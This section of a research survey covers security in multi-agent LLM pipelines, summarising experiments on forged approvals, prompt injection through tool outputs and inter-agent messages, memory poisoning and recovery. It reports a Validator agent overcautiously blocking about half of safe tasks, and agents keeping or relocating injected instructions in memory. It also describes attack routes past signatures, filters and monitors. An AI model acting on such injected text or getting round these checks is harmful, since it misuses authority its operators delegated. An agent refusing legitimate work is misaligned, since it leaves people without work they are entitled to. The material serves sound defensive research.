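The check has to happen in the same step as the action it permits. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 operations in a database, such as granting a role or deleting a file. When software checked the record and made the change in separate steps, another program could alter the record in between. When the researchers forced this to happen, 45.5% of operations were unsafe, the same as with no check. With less contrived timing, at most 0.2% were unsafe. A single database command that checked the conditions and made the change together produced no unsafe results in either test, provided the designers had declared the relevant conditions. The command took a median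 of 0.19 milliseconds.

The designers also have to choose what to check. A simple method is to refuse the action if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. This blocked 80% of the operations in which the change was harmless, such as a new audit note. Checking the conditions the designers had declared blocked none of these operations, but it missed all five hazards they had not declared, including an expired approval. For a reimbursement, the tool might need to confirm that the approval exists, that it is still valid and that nobody has already paid the expense.

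A payment often involves two systems, because the company keeps the ledger and the bank moves the money. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which one service confirmed the authorization and another made the change. When someone withdrew permission between the two steps, the change still went through, which made 9.1% of all operations in the forced test unsafe. They recommend binding the authorization to the action, for example with a token that the second system checks as it acts. The company would have to let the bank use such a check, which carries the same outage risk as a live check for withdrawn permissions.

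In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the guarantee for this kind of check holds only if the record is accurate and current. A dishonest manager who can both approve expenses and edit the ledger can make the ledger match the approval. The company can give those permissions to different people, but the ledger may still be wrong about events outside the computer system. For example, someone has to check whether a supplier delivered the goods.

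## Tests of combined defences and a survey of 197 studies

A payment tool that reads the ledger before it pays has a safeguard that doesn't depend on a signature. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a similar combination, a signed approval plus an independent policy check, in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. They also tested each protection alone to see which one stopped the attack.

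### Four agents and a stolen signing key

The test system has a Supervisor, a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor. The Supervisor is ordinary code that passes each task along in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves documents, the Validator decides whether to approve the task, and the Executor carries it out. The Researcher and the Validator run on the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B.

The Executor works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cause no outside harm. The Executor can change a database of 1,000 email headers from the energy company Enron, so the researchers could count the actions that took effect. They used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

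The Executor can apply two checks. It can require a signed token that covers one task and works once. It can also query a separate program, the policy oracle, to check whether the policy permits the proposed action on the resources involved. The oracle does not use the Validator's assessment.

In the main attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a program that forged approvals. The program held the secret signing key, so its tokens were valid.

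| Protection | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy oracle only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

Once the attacker had the key, the token made no difference. In the paper's words, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The insurance prototype failed for the same reason when the hospital used a shared key to raise its own limit. The insurance agent lacked an independent reference like the policy oracle.

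The paper describes attackers with progressively more credentials, but this comparison covers only the strongest attacker, in a single run of the 60 tasks. Safin and colleagues expect the token to stop attackers who lack the key, but leave testing this to future work.

The oracle scored perfectly, but its original policy copied the safety labels that the researchers used to grade the results, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The researchers then wrote a second policy without using the labels, and it also prevented every unsafe action. However, the same team wrote the tasks and both policies. The second policy checks only the type of action and the resources involved, so a similar policy for payments would not detect a false account number.

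A second attack used a retrieved document that falsely claimed another agent had already approved the task. No unsafe task went through, even without the two checks, because the Validator treated the claim as suspicious. But it also began treating legitimate work as suspicious, and blocked 53 of 108 safe tasks over three runs with both checks on.

The researchers then added an Observer, a model that removes claims of earlier approval before the Validator reads the text. The number of blocked safe tasks fell to eight. The Validator now approved three of 72 unsafe tasks, but the policy oracle stopped all three. The false claims were easy to spot, so the Observer might do worse against a subtler attacker.

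Safin and colleagues measure such errors separately with the Judgment Bypass Rate, the share of attacks on unsafe tasks that get past the Validator's review. With both checks on, the forged approvals had a bypass rate of 100%, even though no unsafe action took place. Someone who looked only at the final actions would not have known that the Validator was compromised.

### Six agents and 14 ways to inject instructions

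*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tests a larger set of defences on six agents that analyse companies' financial filings. The attacker controls text that the agents read but controls none of the agents. The paper lists 14 attack vectors, or ways to get hostile instructions into the system, and tries 50 texts for each.

The defences work as follows:

- Each message between agents carries a signature and a record of its origin, its task and the agents that contributed to it.
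- Filters check the format and length of messages and look for instructions in what should be data.
- Each agent can use only the tools its role requires.
- A monitor looks for unusual patterns in the traffic between agents.

The table shows how often an agent acted outside its permitted scope. In the "None" column, the agents had no defence except written instructions to reject unauthorized requests.

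| Type of attack | None | Signing and provenance | Filters | Limited tools | Monitor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input, 3 vectors | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs, 4 vectors | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents, 4 vectors | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator, 3 vectors | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

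Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first figure is an average over the 14 vectors, but averaging the last column the same way gives about 3.2%, not 4.2%. The paper does not explain the difference, though either figure would be a large improvement.

The experiment tests message signing and provenance tracking as one defence, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The paper's explanation is that injected instructions cannot be used to forge a valid signature. Signing would stop text that imitates a message from another agent, but it would not stop an honest agent from repeating hostile text in a validly signed message. The record of contributors may have helped in such cases, for example by exposing a request from outside the expected delegation path. To find out, the researchers would have had to test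 signatures and the record separately.

The record is a form of call provenance, because it lists agents and tasks. This probably explains why it had no effect on attacks through tool outputs. Defending against those attacks would require data provenance.

The absolute rates may not apply to current systems. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, date from 2024. The paper reports the result for the most vulnerable model for each vector. The researchers revised their hostile texts to get past the agents' written instructions, but they did not adapt them to the four defences. They cite a review that found success rates above 85% for adaptive attacks on other advanced defences.

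The defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow. The filter's false positive rate was 2.3%, and a typical workflow had 15 messages between agents. If the rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, the filter would wrongly flag at least one message in about 29% of harmless workflows.

### Tracing an attack from entry to consequence

Both experiments follow an attack through several agents. Yang and colleagues propose a general way to do this in their survey, *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*. The survey covers 197 works, 115 of them peer reviewed or cited at least ten times. The other 82 are mostly newer, and Yang and colleagues use them more selectively.

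The survey describes each attack by where the attacker starts, which boundaries the attack crosses, and what harm results. An attacker can be outside the system, be an authorized user, control a participating agent, or control shared infrastructure such as a message router. From there, an attack can cross six kinds of boundary:

1. Admission, when an outside document, a user or a new agent enters the system.
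2. Message transfer, when one agent sends information to another.
3. State propagation, when an agent stores something that affects later work.
4. Authority transfer and action, when an agent delegates permission or uses a tool.
5. Collective commitment, when several agents reach a joint decision.
6. Detection and intervention, when a monitor checks or stops the work.

The survey divides the resulting harm into seven types: influence that spreads beyond its source, loss of independence between agents, corrupted group decisions, diverted goals, leaks, misuse of delegated authority, and loss of service.

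Yang and colleagues call misuse of delegated authority a transitive authorization failure. It occurs when instructions, stored information or permissions pass between agents and cause an effect outside their original purpose or scope. Their main example is CFH-Hard, a test of control-flow hijacking in which the violation can be detected only by comparing the final action with the origin and purpose of the whole chain.

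The same kind of gap can cause harm without an attacker. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that divides capacity on a 5G mobile network. The agent gradually lowers the priority of emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the network miss a required deadline for restoring those services. A tool gate that examines one action at a time could not enforce the deadline, because it would need a record of the earlier changes.

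### Why blocking one step leaves other paths

Different paths can also combine or lead to the same harm. For example, a false account number can reach the payment tool even if the company excludes the coding agent from invoice work. If the company also blocks account numbers taken directly from email, an agent might save the number in its memory and use it the following week. The new check would miss the number if the software did not keep the label "email" with it.

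Yang and colleagues write that "local protection does not imply path closure", meaning that protecting one part of a system does not necessarily block every route to a given harm. In Paul and Nandy's tests, for example, signing and provenance almost eliminated attacks through messages between agents, but attacks through tool outputs succeeded as often as before.

The survey therefore recommends that designers state which path a defence blocks, what it can observe, when it can intervene, which components it must trust, and what it can repair if it fails. The policy oracle in the four-agent pipeline, for example, observes the proposed action just before it happens and must trust whoever wrote the policy, but it does not repair the compromised Validator.

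### What 44 evaluations measured

The survey also examines 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them, the set of agents stayed the same throughout each test. In the other two, agents could create new agents, but under a single administrator. These evaluations therefore provide little evidence about what happens when an unknown agent joins, gains trust or loses access, although A2A's Agent Cards exist partly to help unfamiliar agents find each other.

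Changing membership also affects defences that count participants. A rule that tolerates one malicious agent in four is hard to apply if an agent can create ten copies of itself. The authority cut has a similar limit, because it depends on a known list of signers with separate credentials.

Of the 44 works, 20 used a full trace of each run, another 20 used the agents' individual messages or actions, and the remaining four used only outcomes or final answers. Only one of the 20 with full traces, *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), reports an explicit dependency or provenance graph. Its graph, Agent-BOM, links what each agent can do with what it did during a run.

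A full trace may show that A read a hostile invoice, updated its notes and sent B a request, and that B then made a payment, but not necessarily that the payment depended on the invoice. A graph records that link, but Yang and colleagues point out that even a graph does not prove causation. They recommend repeating the run with one step changed or removed. The count covers only works that mainly evaluate security, so it excludes defences that build provenance graphs, such as FORGE.

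Many evaluations also cannot show whether having several agents made an attack worse. Of the 21 works the survey found on attacks that could also succeed against a single agent, only six included a single-agent test for comparison. This comparison matters because, in Wang and Mannby's work on coding assistants, Claude Code's orchestrator made far more errors when a weaker agent read the forged files for it.

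### Why success rates from different tests cannot be compared

Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different events. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. Similarly, the paper says, a new medical treatment should not be judged by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

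The number of attempts alone can change the result. If an attack has a 10% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

One researcher could report 10% and another 65% for the same attack on the same system.

Reported success rates also depend on the denominator. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious content in agents' memories and followed it through later tasks. The content remained in memory in 84.2% of all cases. In 59.6% of those cases, the agent later recalled it, relied on it and caused the intended harm. The complete attack succeeded in 50.3% of all cases. Any of these three figures could be reported as the success rate.

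The tests in this table differ even more:

| Test | Cases counted | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Safin and colleagues | Unsafe tasks | The Executor carries out the task |
| Paul and Nandy | Attempts on the most vulnerable of three models | An agent acts outside its permitted scope |
| A2ASecBench, script injection | Attempts to return a hostile document | The document reaches the client agent |
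| Chen and colleagues | All cases | The content stays in memory and later causes harm |

The 0% for the policy oracle and the 4.2% for Paul and Nandy's four defences therefore do not show that the oracle is safer. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable when the attacks, the models and the definition of success stay the same. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count and, for attacks that spread, how many reach each stage.

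### Copies that remain after an attack

Stopping an attack does not restore the system to its earlier state. By the time someone removes the hostile invoice, agents may have copied its contents into memories and files, granted permissions because of it, or created other agents that carry the same text. Yang and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops further spread, from recovery, which means finding the copies, withdrawing permissions, repairing stored data and checking that the system is safe again. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

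*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes how this happens in OpenClaw. When an agent creates a subagent, the subagent can receive a copy of its parent's entire memory. If an administrator later deletes a hostile instruction from the parent, the subagent keeps its copy and may still act on it. The paper proposes a shared log of withdrawn items, which each subagent must check before it relies on anything it inherited. This requires software that can match the log entry to the subagent's copy, which is harder if the subagent has summarized the text.

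*Bad Memory* (2026) reports that models sometimes refused to follow a malicious instruction but left it in a memory file, where a later session or a weaker model could read it. Some agents moved risky instructions to a more trusted location.

Information can also become dangerous when agents lose its context. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an attacker puts payment instructions valid until 30 June in a document for a new supplier. The agent stores the account but not the expiry date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice to the obsolete account.

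An agent may still use a record that a system has marked as withdrawn. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave agent memory systems an old policy and its replacement. One old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1 million. Graphiti returned the withdrawn policy by default, and mem0 did so when the researchers turned off a filter. Agents that used these two systems took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Telling the models to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was current. A filter that removed withdrawn records before the models saw them lowered the rate to zero.

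Provenance would not have helped, because the old policy did come from the company. The software also had to check whether the policy was still valid when the agent read it.

In the MemSecBench tests, agents deleted malicious memories without losing useful ones in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases. A provenance graph could help by showing which later records and actions depended on the hostile text. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that follows these links and repeats only the affected steps. The method improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some faults came back. Such repairs also cover only the known copies of the hostile text. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that users and auditors be able to reopen a repair after the system has declared it complete.

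The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an earlier version of an agent's memory can repeat payments or bring back withdrawn permissions. Suppose B pays an invoice, and the company then restores B's memory from a copy made before the payment. B may see the invoice as unpaid and send a new request with slightly different wording, which the bank treats as a separate order. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to return to an earlier state.

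A single-use authorization could prevent the second payment if the bank keeps its own list of used authorizations, which restoring B's memory does not affect. But if the original payment went to an attacker, the restore will not bring the money back, and the company would have to ask the bank to recover it.
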